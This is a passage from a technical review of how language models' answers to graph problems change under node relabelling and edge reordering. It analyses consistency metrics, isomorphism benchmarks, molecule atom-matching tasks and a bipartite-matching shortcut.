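Consistency can mean that all k answers for a graph agree after translation, or that all k answers are right. If only agreement is scored, a model that always says "no" gets a perfect score. One way to prevent this is to include questions with different correct answers and score them separately, as Thushalika and colleagues do with relabelled copies and non-isomorphic pairs. Answers should also have to match exactly to count as agreeing. de Zarzà and colleagues compare each reply with a reference solution using a numerical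 score for similarity in meaning. This can work for long explanations, but in a graph question "node 3" and "node 4" are different answers even though they are similar as text.

To require correct answers, let x_ij be 1 if the model gets graph i right under labelling j and 0 if it does not. The share of graphs that it always gets right is

C = (1/N) Σ_i (x_i1 × x_i2 × … × x_ik).

Thomas and Thomas call this the Semantic Consistency Rate. A model that always gives the same answer no longer scores 100%, unless that answer is right for every graph. But C depends heavily on accuracy and on the number of versions. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, C is 81% with two versions, 35% with ten and 12% with twenty. Two studies that use different numbers of versions can therefore report very different values of C for the same model.

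Their other main measure, the Conditional Inconsistency Rate, starts from the items that a model gets right in a reference version. It is the share of these for which the model gets at least one other version wrong:

CIR = (number of items right in the reference version but wrong in some other) / (number of items right in the reference version).

The rate excludes items that the model never gets right, so it doesn't penalise a model for questions it can't answer at all. It also misses some failures. A model that answers "yes" to every question has a rate of zero, because any "yes" that is right in the reference version is also right in the others. Graphs also have no natural reference labelling. An experimenter can use the labels in the original data set, or use each labelling as the reference in turn and pool the results.

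Thomas and Thomas also propose a significance test, Cochran's Q, although they don't report any results from it. Let C_j be the number of graphs that the model gets right under labelling j, R_i the number of labellings under which it gets graph i right, and T the total number of right answers. Then

Q = (k − 1)(k Σ_j C_j² − T²) / (kT − Σ_i R_i²).

If the model's accuracy is really the same under all versions, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten versions, a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level. The test can detect a naming scheme that makes many graphs harder, but not changes from right to wrong that are offset by changes from wrong to right, so it is poorly suited to random permutations.

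With two versions, Q reduces to McNemar's statistic, (L − G)²/(L + G). For the hardware example this is (31 − 60)²/91 = 9.2, far above the 5% threshold of 3.8, but the interval from resampling whole pieces of code included zero. The two results disagree because McNemar's test treats the assertions as independent.

Thomas and Thomas suggest applying Cochran's Q to each theorem separately, which requires several runs of every version. With only one run per version, Q always equals k − 1, where k is the number of versions, if the model gets some versions right and others wrong, whether it fails once or nine times. With repeated runs, the test can show whether the chance of a right answer on one graph depends on the labelling.

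### Two invented models with 90% accuracy

An invented example shows how much these measures can differ. Two models answer one question about each of 100 graphs, under 10 labellings per graph, and both have a mean accuracy of 90%. The first, the fixed-error model, fails on the same 10 graphs under every labelling. The second is the scattered-error model, and each of its 1,000 answers has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

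The fixed-error model gets 90 graphs right under all ten labellings. The scattered-error model does so for each graph with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35, so it should get about 35 right under all ten. The table gives the expected values of the other measures.

| Measure | Fixed errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Expected change in mean accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| Graphs right under all 10 labellings | 90 | about 35 |
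| Correct answers lost between two labellings | 0% | 10% |
| Flip rate between two labellings | 0% | 18% |
| Typical variation in accuracy across labellings (standard deviation) | 0 points | about 3 points |
| Mean Invariance Gap | 0 | about 0.23 |
| Conditional Inconsistency Rate | 0% | about 61% |

The conditional rate for scattered errors is 1 − 0.9⁹, because a graph that the model gets right in the reference version can still be answered wrongly under each of the nine other labellings. Cochran's Q would usually not detect this instability. All ten labellings have the same expected accuracy, so Q would exceed its threshold only about 5% of the time.

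The fixed-error model could get its better scores without using graph structure, because some shortcuts, such as counting mentions of a node, still work after relabelling. The scattered errors could be random variation that would also occur with identical prompts, so they don't show that the labels caused the failures.

A model's accuracy on a single item determines its Invariance Gap on that item, but its overall accuracy doesn't determine its mean gap. The two invented models have the same overall accuracy and very different mean gaps. The example therefore also contradicts a claim in *FormInv*, where Thomas and Thomas found a correlation of −0.965 between accuracy and mean gap across nine models and described such a correlation as algebraically inevitable.

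The number of graphs limits how precisely an experiment can measure consistency, and testing more labellings of the same graphs does not make up for having too few. Thomas and Thomas calculate that, for a true rate of 75%, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 50 items, 8 with 100 and 6 with 200.

### How much of consistency is accuracy?

Thomas and Thomas tested how far differences in consistency between real models follow from accuracy. In their main experiment, nine models judged 366 items true or false, made up of 50 true mathematical statements and their rewordings. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 86.0% and judged every version correctly for 50% of the statements. For DeepSeek V3, the figures were 96.4% and 82%, so the two models differed by about 10 points in accuracy and 32 points in consistency.

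To find out how much of the gap in consistency between models came from accuracy alone, they shuffled each model's right and wrong marks at random across all items, 10,000 times. Shuffling keeps a model's accuracy but breaks any link between versions of the same theorem. The shuffled data had a gap of 40.3 points, even larger than the real one. A rough calculation gives a similar gap. With six versions of each theorem, a model with 86% accuracy would get all six right about 40% of the time (0.86⁶), and a model with 96.4% accuracy about 80% of the time (0.964⁶). Most of the difference in raw consistency therefore follows from accuracy. The real consistency rates were on average 9 points higher than the shuffled ones, so errors tended to fall on the same theorems.

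They then compared the models on the 43 theorems that all of them judged correctly in the standard wording. Claude Haiku 4.5 got at least one rewording wrong for 41.9% of these theorems, and DeepSeek V3 for 4.7%. Random variation explains little of this. When they ran each item eight times at temperature 0.7, Haiku sometimes changed from right to wrong on 37.5% of the theorems it knew. On 35.4%, the change was systematic, meaning that no more than a quarter of the runs were right for at least one rewording.

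The conditional rate removes one effect of accuracy, because every model starts with the same theorems and gets them all right. *FormInv* calls the rate "largely orthogonal to accuracy" in its conference abstract, but the full paper says only that the rate adds control for difficulty, "not independence from accuracy". Across the nine models, the rate's correlation with accuracy in the standard wording was −0.57, compared with +0.65 for raw consistency. With so few models, the −0.57 could be due to chance.

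On the 43 shared theorems, accuracy over all versions still ranged from 87% to 97%. If errors were independent, those accuracies would give conditional rates of about 57% and 17% over six rewordings. That 40-point gap is close to the 37 points that Thomas and Thomas observed, so small differences in accuracy on the rewordings still compound. Each change from right to wrong is a real failure of invariance, but the rate depends on how many rewordings the test includes.

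*InvariantBench*, by Wasi, Khan and colleagues, applies the same idea to a wider range of problems. It has 1,200 starting problems, each in four equivalent forms, covering 16 tasks and 12 kinds of change. Among the 15 language models tested, changing the form reduced accuracy by 1–5% for strong models and by more than 10 percentage points for smaller ones. Most models were fully consistent on fewer than 5% of problems, the best on more than 48%, and humans on more than 98%.

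These consistency figures also need to be read alongside accuracy. If full consistency requires four right answers and errors are independent, consistency rates of 5%, 48% and 98% correspond to accuracies of 47%, 83% and 99.5% respectively. A model could therefore score far below humans on consistency just by making more mistakes, even if it isn't unusually sensitive to the form of the problem.

*FormInv* rewords mathematical statements, and the overall results of *InvariantBench* combine many kinds of change, so neither benchmark tests node relabelling alone. Rewording can also change a statement's meaning, a risk that relabelling avoids. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 of their own automatically generated paraphrases that changed a logical connective, and seven were wrong. Some had turned "if A, then B" into "A exactly when B". A program can check a relabelled graph by applying π⁻¹ to the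 new edge list and confirming that the result is the original graph.

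## Tests that ask whether two graphs are the same

The most direct use of relabelling is to show a model a graph and a relabelled copy and ask whether the two are isomorphic. The right answer for these pairs is always yes, so the experimenter also needs pairs of non-isomorphic graphs.

### IsoBench

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2024) included an early version of this test in *IsoBench*, a benchmark that mainly compared text with images. The test had 128 pairs of graphs. For 64 pairs, they relabelled the nodes of the first graph at random to produce the second. For the other 64, they generated two separate graphs with the same numbers of nodes and edges, so that counting would not tell them apart. The models saw each pair as two adjacency matrices, a description in words or, if they could process images, a picture.

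GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judged 62.5% of the pairs of graphs correctly from matrices, 57.0% from descriptions and 50.0% from pictures. Claude 3 Opus, from Anthropic, scored 50.0%, 53.1% and 51.6%. Random guessing would average 50%. It would score at least 62.5% (80 of 128 pairs) only about three times in a thousand, but GPT-4 Turbo's 62.5% was the best of 18 scores on the task. If all 18 came from guessing, the best would reach 62.5% about one time in twenty.

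Nine of the 18 scores are exactly 50.0%. Random guessing gets exactly 64 of 128 answers right only 7% of the time, so it would produce about one or two such scores in 18. A model that gives every pair the same answer always gets exactly 64 right. Fu and colleagues noticed that the open models in their benchmark tended to give a default answer whatever the input, and the scores suggest that some of the commercial models did the same on this task. Accuracy alone can't show whether the default was yes or no.

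The theoretical difficulty of graph isomorphism does not explain the low scores. Unless the random graphs were tiny, a model could have told most of the non-isomorphic pairs apart by comparing how many neighbours their nodes have.

### Scoring the two kinds of pair separately

Thushalika and colleagues designed their test with the problem of default answers in mind. They used 400 pairs of non-isomorphic graphs, with 8 to 15 nodes per graph, in four groups of 100 pairs. Depending on the group, the two graphs in a pair differed in the number of nodes, the number of edges, both, or neither. In the last group, the two graphs also had the same degree sequence, which is the sorted list of how many neighbours each node has. In the pair that the paper illustrates, one graph contains triangles and the other contains rings of four nodes.

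Each of the 400 isomorphic pairs consisted of a random connected graph and a relabelled copy. The graphs had 5, 10, 15 or 20 nodes, with 100 pairs of each size.

The experimenters tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each model ran at temperature 0 and received both kinds of pair in the same run, so it could not infer the answer from how the question was asked. One prompt was a bare question. The other, the instructed prompt, defined isomorphism, explained that node identifiers are arbitrary and listed properties worth comparing, such as degree sequences and cycles. It also warned that matching statistics don't prove isomorphism and instructed the model to return only a label.

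The models received the graphs as edge lists, adjacency matrices or "edge indices". Thushalika and colleagues describe an edge index as a sequence of source nodes and a sequence of target nodes. But in their example they write the four-node ring as [0, 1], [0, 3], [1, 2], [2, 3], which differs from an edge list only in its punctuation. If the models received that version, any difference in results between the two formats is due to syntax.

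The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of isomorphic pairs that a model judges correctly, and the true-negative rate (TNR) is the same share for non-isomorphic pairs. Suppose a model ignores the graphs and answers "isomorphic" with some fixed probability q. Then TPR = q and TNR = 1 − q, so its balanced accuracy is

(TPR + TNR) / 2 = (q + 1 − q) / 2 = 50%.

This holds for any q, including q = 0, a model that always answers "non-isomorphic". A preference for one answer regardless of the input is called response bias. Statisticians often rescale balanced accuracy so that such a model scores zero:

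J = TPR + TNR − 1.

1 − TNR is the share of non-isomorphic pairs that the model calls isomorphic, so J measures how much more often the model answers "isomorphic" for isomorphic pairs than for non-isomorphic ones. A perfect model has a J of 100 percentage points.

Each cell in the table lists the true-positive rate, the true-negative rate and J, in that order. The rates are percentages from Thushalika and colleagues, and J is calculated from those two rates.

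| Model and prompt | Edge list | Edge index | Adjacency matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, bare question | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.5 / 100.0 / 0.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instructed | 11.2 / 99.8 / 11.0 | 16.0 / 98.8 / 14.8 | 18.0 / 91.5 / 9.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, bare question | 0.2 / 100.0 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 100.0 / 0.2 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 |
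| Llama 3.3 70B, bare question | 11.2 / 98.8 / 10.0 | 6.0 / 99.5 / 5.5 | 2.0 / 97.5 / −0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructed | 31.5 / 99.0 / 30.5 | 39.2 / 98.2 / 37.4 | 4.5 / 100.0 / 4.5 |

All true-negative rates are at least 91.5%, and no true-positive rate exceeds 39.2%. Each rate is based on 400 pairs, so sampling error is small. The 95% interval for Llama's 39.2% runs from 34.6% to 44.1%, and the interval for a rate of 0% has an upper limit of 1%.

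Gemini got every non-isomorphic pair right, including all the pairs with matching degree sequences, but it also called nearly every relabelled copy non-isomorphic. Because it gave the same answer for almost every pair, its answers contain almost no information about the graphs, and its perfect score on the non-isomorphic pairs doesn't show that it can compare them.

A model with a J of zero may still have information about whether two graphs are isomorphic. For example, it might assign "isomorphic" a probability of 30% for every isomorphic pair and 5% for every other pair. At temperature 0, it would then answer "non-isomorphic" every time, even though its probabilities separate the two classes perfectly. An experimenter could detect this from the probabilities but not from the answers alone.

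### Where some discrimination remains

With the instructed prompt, J reached 37.4 points for Llama on edge indices and 14.8 for GPT-4o-mini. These answers do depend on the graphs, but it is harder to tell whether the models are comparing the graphs' structure, because the two classes also differ in simpler ways.

GPT-4o-mini with the instructed prompt had a J of 9.5 points on adjacency matrices. The published percentages show that it wrongly answered "isomorphic" 40 times across the three formats: 34 times on matrices, 5 times on edge indices and once on an edge list. Of these errors, 36 were on pairs with the same degree sequence and 4 were on pairs with different numbers of edges. So at least 30 of the 34 matrix errors were on pairs with the same degree sequence, and there were only 100 such pairs.

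GPT-4o-mini therefore answered "isomorphic" for at least 30% of the non-isomorphic pairs with matching degree sequences, but for only 18% of the isomorphic pairs. Its positive J on matrices comes entirely from pairs with different numbers of nodes or edges. On pairs where both numbers were the same, it did worse than a model that ignored the graphs.

Llama did better on these hard pairs. With the instructed prompt, it wrongly called pairs with the same degree sequence isomorphic only 4 times across all three formats. On edge indices, it therefore called at most 4% of these pairs isomorphic, compared with 39.2% of the true copies, so differences in node counts, edge counts or degree sequences can't explain its result.

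Graph size might explain the models' results, at least in part. The non-isomorphic pairs all had 8 to 15 nodes, but half of the isomorphic pairs had 5 or 20. A rule that ignores edges and answers "isomorphic" only when a graph has fewer than 8 or more than 15 nodes would get half of the isomorphic pairs right and all of the non-isomorphic ones. Its J would be 50 points and its balanced accuracy 75%, better than every model in the test.

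A tendency to accept very small graphs could account for much of Llama's score, since accepting only the five-node pairs would give a J of 25 points. Llama probably didn't follow exactly this rule. It accepted 157 copies in its best condition, and only 100 copies had five nodes, so at least 57 were larger. Thushalika and colleagues did not report true-positive rates by graph size, which would show whether Llama's success was confined to the smallest graphs. They also caution that they generated the two classes with different procedures, so the classes may differ in other ways, such as density or symmetry. A cleaner test would pair each graph from the isomorphic set with two relabelled copies, one with the same structure and one with an edge moved to change the structure but not the size.

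The instructions helped Llama on edge indices, raising its true-positive rate from 6.0% to 39.2% while its true-negative rate fell by only 1.3 points. If the prompt had just made the model more likely to answer "isomorphic", the two rates would have moved by similar amounts in opposite directions. On matrices, the same instructions raised the true-positive rate by only 2.5 points. The statement that names are arbitrary may be less useful there because an adjacency matrix contains no written node names, but that is a guess.

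### The missing identical pair

The main title of *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure: Large Language Models Fail at Graph Isomorphism* follows from logic alone, since a model can reject every non-isomorphic pair without comparing the graphs. It may even overstate Gemini's ability, because always answering "non-isomorphic" does not require detecting differences.

The harder question is whether relabelling caused the failures. To answer it, the experimenter needs to show the model a graph G together with an exact copy of itself, under the same labels. Write h(G, H) for the model's answer to a pair. Invariance to relabelling requires

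h(G, π(G)) = h(G, G),

where π(G) is the relabelled copy. Thushalika and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. As they acknowledge, without the identical pair (G, G) they can't separate the effect of relabelling from a preference for one answer.

Two very different models would produce Gemini's results. One always answers "non-isomorphic". The other compares the two texts and answers "isomorphic" only if they match. An identical pair would distinguish them:

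| How the model decides | Different graphs | Relabelled copy | Identical copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "non-isomorphic" | right | wrong | wrong |
| Compares the two texts | right | wrong | right |
| Compares the structures | right | right | right |

If Gemini always answers "non-isomorphic", it fails the task, but not because of the labels. A model that compares the texts describing the two graphs would depend entirely on the labels, a clear case of surface matching.

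For a model between these extremes, the effect of relabelling is the true-positive rate on identical pairs minus the rate on relabelled ones. Llama's best rate on relabelled copies was 39.2%. If it answered "isomorphic" for 95% of identical pairs, relabelling would lower its rate by about 56 points. If it did so for only 40%, relabelling would have almost no effect, and the low rate would come from a general tendency to answer "not isomorphic".

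The experiment may have included a few identical pairs by accident. Five labelled nodes can form 728 different connected graphs, which have 21 distinct structures. If each of the 728 is equally likely, a random relabelling reproduces the original graph with probability 21/728, or about 3%. About three of the 100 five-node pairs would therefore be identical, unless the program discarded such pairs. With the instructed prompt, Gemini accepted none of the 400 pairs in any format, which fits always answering "no" better than comparing the texts. But this is weak evidence, because it depends on about three pairs that may not have been in the data.

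A model can accept identical pairs by matching strings, so accepting them would not show that it compares structures. It would help to add pairs with similar texts but different structures, which the experimenter could make by keeping the labels and moving one edge. Swapping only two labels in a larger graph would also leave most of the text intact, but would keep the structure the same. A model that judges by textual similarity would tend to accept both kinds of pair, although only the second kind is isomorphic.

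### Asking for the matching

In all these tests, the models answered with a single label. Even a simple method such as colour refinement takes several rounds of comparison, and a model that must answer at once has nowhere to write down intermediate results. Thushalika and colleagues did not test prompts that ask for written reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash can reason before it answers, depending on a setting that they do not report. Their results therefore can't show whether the models would recognise relabelled copies if they worked through the comparison.

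In another kind of test, the experimenter tells the model that two graphs are isomorphic and asks which node in one corresponds to which node in the other. A bias toward answering yes or no can't affect the score, because no default answer works. If only one matching is correct, the chance of guessing it at random for graphs with n nodes is 1/n!.

In *How Do Large Language Models Understand Graph Patterns?*, Dai, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave seven models this task. They replaced node numbers between 0 and 35 with shuffled numbers between 100 and 135. On graphs with 25 to 35 nodes, Claude 3 Opus found a correct matching for 100% of the pairs written as edge lists and 20% of those written as adjacency lists. GPT-4o scored 94% and 0%, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, scored 32% and 0%.

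The two highest scores are suspicious. The undirected graphs of this size had about 248 edges on average, yet Claude and GPT-4o did at least as well on them as on graphs with 5 to 15 nodes, where both scored 94% with edge lists. The order of the edges could explain this. Take the ring 0-1, 0-3, 1-2, 2-3 and replace its labels in place, so that the list becomes

102-100, 102-103, 100-101, 101-103.

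The first edge in each list gives 0→102 and 1→100, and the rest of the matching follows in the same way. This requires no search or understanding of the whole graph, and it works equally well for 4 edges or 248. Dai and colleagues do not mention sorting the new edge list when they describe the relabelling.

Dai and colleagues also read the models' written answers. About 30% of the answers from Claude and GPT-4o counted each node's neighbours and matched nodes with equal counts, while most of the others compared the edge lists directly. o1-mini used neighbour counts in 89% of its answers, and they attribute its lower accuracy to counting mistakes. That may be right, but if the lists did keep their order, comparing them directly was a shortcut around the real problem, and o1-mini mostly didn't use it.

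### Reasoning models and molecules

The closest evidence on stronger reasoning models comes from chemistry. A molecule is a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and chemists often write it in SMILES notation, which lists the atoms along a walk through the molecule. Ethanol is CCO if the walk starts at the end carbon and OCC if it starts at the oxygen. If the atoms are numbered from 0 in order of appearance, atoms 0, 1 and 2 of the first string correspond to atoms 2, 1 and 0 of the second.

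Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, asked models to match the atoms between two strings describing the same molecule, for 92 molecules with up to 25 non-hydrogen atoms. They chose molecules without symmetry so that only one matching was correct, and they gave no partial credit. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, got none right when both strings came from random walks.

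OpenAI's o3-mini scored 5.4%, 27.2% and 50.0% at its low, medium and high reasoning settings. Its average output grew from about 1,500 tokens per question to 14,700 and then 35,600. DeepSeek R1 scored 52.2% when a program extracted its answers from badly formatted replies. Without that program it scored 4.3%, because formatting errors were counted as failures to match atoms.

Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Thushalika and colleagues tested, got 18.5% right with its largest reasoning budget, far below o3-mini's best score. But guessing would almost never produce a complete matching. The model can sometimes match the nodes of two differently written graphs when given room to reason, so its true-positive rate of almost zero does not reflect a general inability to do so.

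The reasoning models' accuracy still depended on how the molecule was written. Runcie and colleagues also tested pairs of strings that started at random atoms but then followed the same standard rules, so they shared stretches of identical text. At its high setting, o3-mini scored 62.0% on these pairs, 12 points higher than on fully random ones. Runcie and colleagues suggest that the model could match the shared stretches directly, without considering the molecular graph.

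Molecules also contain clues that plain graphs do not. Rewriting a SMILES string changes the order of the atoms but not their chemical elements, so a single chlorine atom is easy to find in both versions. In one example, a summary of o3-mini's reasoning describes the model starting from such distinctive atoms and working outwards, but it still matched one ring in the wrong direction. On a plain graph with random labels, a model would have to find such starting points from the connections alone.

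Some newer benchmarks include related tasks. *From Answers to States* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, has 157 pairs of strings for the same molecule and 143 pairs in which a chemical change produces a different one. It combines both kinds into one score, so always answering "same" would earn 52.3%, the same problem as in IsoBench. *TACIT Benchmark* (2026) asks whether two drawings with different layouts show the same graph, so it tests image processing as well as graph comparison. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) covers nine tasks for reasoning models, from finding the highest number of neighbours to computing a graph's diameter, but does not test isomorphism.

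No published results from late 2025 or 2026 appear to test leading reasoning models on judging relabelled copies of plain graphs. The true-positive rates of 0–39.2% come from older or smaller models that had to answer without written reasoning, so they are not reliable estimates for the strongest current models.

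## Tests that ask the same graph question under many labellings

An experimenter can ask a model an ordinary question about one graph, such as how many triangles it contains, and then ask it again under new labels. Herbst and colleagues did this for 49 tasks from the Erdős benchmark, with 100 graphs per task and ten labellings of each graph. Including their tests of edge order and format, the study covers more than 1.5 million answers.

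The tests used six open models. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B are general-purpose models with about 3 and 7 billion parameters (learned weights). G1-3B and G1-7B are the same two models after further training on Erdős problems. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B are larger and reason before answering, but had no special training on graphs.

On the original prompts, the two Qwen models averaged 24% and 34% accuracy, the two G1 models 63% and 69%, and gpt-oss-120B 88%. A model that starts at 24% has much less accuracy to lose than one that starts at 88%, which complicates comparisons between the models.

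### Larger falls in accuracy, smaller spread in answers

Relabelling clearly changed accuracy on some tasks, and the changes were larger for G1 than for Qwen, the model it came from. But G1 seemed less sensitive to labels than Qwen on questions with numerical answers, where the gap between its highest and lowest answers for the same graph was generally smaller.

The two results are compatible because the measures depend on accuracy in opposite ways. Qwen-3B solved 14% of the original bipartite matching problems (explained below), so relabelling could lower its accuracy by at most 14 points. G1-3B solved 79%, so its accuracy could fall much further.

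High accuracy makes a low spread easier to achieve. A model that gets a graph right under all ten labellings has a spread of zero on that graph, while a model that is usually wrong must repeat the same wrong answer ten times to reach zero. Training that makes a model better at arithmetic and counting will therefore reduce its spread, even if the training doesn't target labels.

Herbst and colleagues interpret their result this way. They found that higher accuracy usually came with smaller spread, and they attribute G1's smaller spread mainly to better performance rather than to a general invariance. The exceptions were in the benchmark's hardest category, where G1's answers sometimes varied less than Qwen's even though its accuracy was hardly any higher.

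Steadier answers without better accuracy may mean that a model is giving a default answer. The clearest published sign of this comes from questions about betweenness centrality, which measures how often a node lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. Qwen-3B got 1% of these questions right and G1-3B got 38%. But G1-3B scored between 37% and 39% whether the prompt gave the graph as a sorted edge list, a shuffled one, an adjacency list or an adjacency matrix. Given a matrix, G1-3B listed a node's neighbours correctly only 4% of the time, so it can hardly have been finding shortest paths.

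G1-3B probably answers zero to most of these questions, which is correct for any node that lies on no shortest path between two others. Answering zero would pass any relabelling test and score well above Qwen in accuracy without using the graph.

### The shortcut in bipartite matching

A bipartite graph has two groups of nodes, and every edge joins a node in one group to a node in the other. For example, edges might link workers to the jobs they can do. A matching is a set of edges that don't share any nodes, so each worker gets at most one job. The task is to find a matching with as many edges as possible.

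Herbst and colleagues noticed that in the Erdős graphs for this task, the nodes on one side were always numbered 1 to x and those on the other x+1 to n. They suggest that G1 learned to rely on this pattern during further training, and that its accuracy fell after relabelling because the two sides no longer formed separate blocks of numbers.

A small invented graph shows how such a shortcut could work. One side is {1, 2, 3}, the other is {4, 5, 6}, and the edges are

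1-4, 1-5, 2-5, 2-6, 3-6.

One rule is to match each number that comes first in a pair with its first partner that is still free. This gives 1-4, 2-5 and 3-6, which is the largest possible matching. Because the lower number in every pair belongs to the first side, the rule can be applied without working out which nodes are on which side.

Now relabel the nodes by 1→2, 2→5, 3→3, 4→6, 5→4, 6→1 and sort the edges again:

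1-3, 1-5, 2-4, 2-6, 4-5.

The sides are now {2, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 6}. The rule matches 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. It then reaches node 4, which is already matched, and stops with two edges. The correct answer still has three edges: 1-3, 2-6 and 4-5. A solver that worked out the two sides from the connections, or used a general matching algorithm, would find three edges under either labelling.

Even with the original labels, the rule doesn't solve every bipartite graph. For example, it would miss the best matching if node 1 took node 2's only possible partner first. But it could be right often enough for training to reinforce it, and accuracy on test graphs numbered the same way would not reveal the problem. Random relabelling almost always would, because with ten nodes on each side, it leaves the two sides numbered in separate blocks only about once in 92,000 relabellings.

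The models also failed when the labels stayed the same. Herbst and colleagues kept the original numbering but shuffled the edge list and wrote many pairs with the higher number first. G1-7B's accuracy at bipartite matching fell from 85.0% to 7.9%. G1-3B scored 73% on the sorted list and 15% on the shuffled one. The two sides of each graph were still numbered 1 to x and x+1 to n, so a model that had only learned to separate low numbers from high ones should have scored higher.

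G1 may instead have learned to assign the first number in each pair to one side and the second to the other. Swapping the numbers within a pair breaks this rule, and so does relabelling, because the lower number can then belong to either side. The fall after relabelling is good evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't show whether the shortcut depends on the numbers themselves or on their order in each pair.

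Two further tests could separate these explanations. One is to relabel the nodes only within each side, which changes almost every edge but keeps the two blocks of numbers. If accuracy stayed high, the model would depend on the blocks rather than on particular labels. The other is to keep the original labels and edge order but swap the two numbers in some of the pairs.

The fully shuffled list also lowered gpt-oss-120B's accuracy, from 94.0% to 69.7%, although this model had no special training on Erdős. The shuffled lists may have been harder for it to search. A grading program that accepted an edge only in its original direction would also lower the score, because the model would sometimes copy the swapped pairs.

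### What edge order does without any relabelling

The experiments covered all 49 tasks, and the effects of shuffling varied greatly. The table gives G1-3B's percentage accuracy on seven of them. The node labels are the same in all four columns, and the results for shuffled lists are averages over ten shuffles.

| Task | Sorted edge list | Shuffled edge list | Sorted adjacency list | Adjacency matrix |
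|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a node's neighbours | 95 | 75 | 100 | 4 |
| Finding common neighbours | 90 | 64 | 92 | 16 |
| Counting triangles | 68 | 26 | 39 | 13 |
| Bipartite matching | 73 | 15 | 40 | 4 |
| Counting edges | 97 | 83 | 11 | 7 |
| Breadth-first search | 91 | 94 | 98 | 7 |
| Betweenness centrality | 39 | 39 | 39 | 37 |

Herbst and colleagues attribute the lower scores on shuffled edge lists to each node's edges no longer being close together in the text. Results on adjacency lists, which keep each node's neighbours together even when shuffled, support this explanation. G1-3B listed neighbours correctly 100% of the time from sorted adjacency lists and 96% of the time when both the nodes and their neighbours were in random order.

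But locality can't be the whole explanation. Breadth-first search requires looking up the neighbours of one node after another, so scattered edges should make it much harder, yet G1-3B scored slightly higher on it after shuffling.

Counting edges went wrong for a different reason. An adjacency list contains every undirected edge twice, so the number of entries has to be halved. G1-3B's accuracy was 97% on the sorted edge list but 11% on the adjacency list. It was also only about 12% on shuffled edge lists that gave every undirected edge in both directions, although the prompt pointed this out. The model had apparently learned to count written pairs, which works on the edge lists it saw in training, but the number of pairs depends on how the graph is written.

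Average accuracy conceals how many individual answers change from one shuffle to the next. The published standard deviations allow a rough estimate. Let p_i be, as before, the share of versions of graph i that the model gets right, here over shuffles. If the shuffles are independent, the variance of mean accuracy over N graphs is

V = (1/N²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

The average flip rate between two shuffles is the mean of 2p_i(1 − p_i), where p_i is the model's chance of answering correctly on graph i. This equals 2NV, where N is the number of graphs and V is the variance in accuracy across shuffles. For counting triangles, the standard deviation was 3.6 percentage points, which gives a flip rate of 2 × 100 × 0.036², or about 26%. If the model were equally likely to succeed on every graph, the rate would be 38%. A good part of its success therefore depends on the shuffle.

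For betweenness centrality, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points, and the flip rate comes out at 0.5%. With only ten shuffles, either estimate could easily be off by half, but the contrast is far too large for that to matter. One would expect this contrast if G1-3B gives a fixed answer to nearly all of the betweenness questions.

### Orders that help with the problem

A good order of edges can raise accuracy as much as a bad one lowers it. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared edge lists in random order with lists ordered by a breadth-first search from a random node or by a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as possible before backtracking. All the lists used the same format.

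The main results are for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, at temperature 0. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, averaged over five prompt styles.

| Task | Random order | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are two nodes connected? | 78.36 | 89.43 | 85.21 |
| Is there a cycle? | 64.50 | 72.71 | 67.93 |
| Shortest path | 30.14 | 51.29 | 45.43 |
| Path through every node once | 31.50 | 42.86 | 52.43 |
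| Topological sort | 46.93 | 55.43 | 63.21 |

On the connectivity task, breadth-first order beat random order by 8 to 17 percentage points in all five prompt styles. Ge and colleagues emphasise relative gains in their text, so the "12.73%" improvement in finding cycles is a rise of 8.2 percentage points.

Ge and colleagues suspect that the models' positional encodings and attention give too much weight to some parts of the text. That may contribute, but a simpler explanation fits the pattern across tasks. For both shortest paths and topological sorting (arranging the nodes of a directed graph so that every edge points forwards), the best order is the one in which an algorithm for the task would read the edges. Breadth-first search is the standard method for finding shortest paths in graphs without edge weights, and depth-first search is a standard method for topological sorting. The shortest-path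 graphs in the study had weighted edges, for which breadth-first search alone is not enough, but a list that moves outwards step by step still makes routes easier to follow.

For connectivity questions, listing the graph in search order reveals part of the answer. The search lists each connected part of the graph completely before starting the next, so two connected nodes always appear in the same stretch of text. A model could use this without tracing any path. Listing the graph in random order removes this clue.

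Ge and colleagues also had the model predict a paper's category in real citation networks from the categories of linked papers. The order of the edges usually mattered less on this task. Listing the edges of the most central papers first gave the largest gain, raising accuracy on one data set from 72.0% to 82.7%.

Researchers have often paid little attention to the order in which they list a graph's edges. Ge and colleagues note that earlier studies commonly used random order, and *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual practice as raw edge lists or plain descriptions "without any special treatment". A difference of ten points between two such studies may come from the order in which a graph library listed the edges.

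### How an order effect can pass for a label effect

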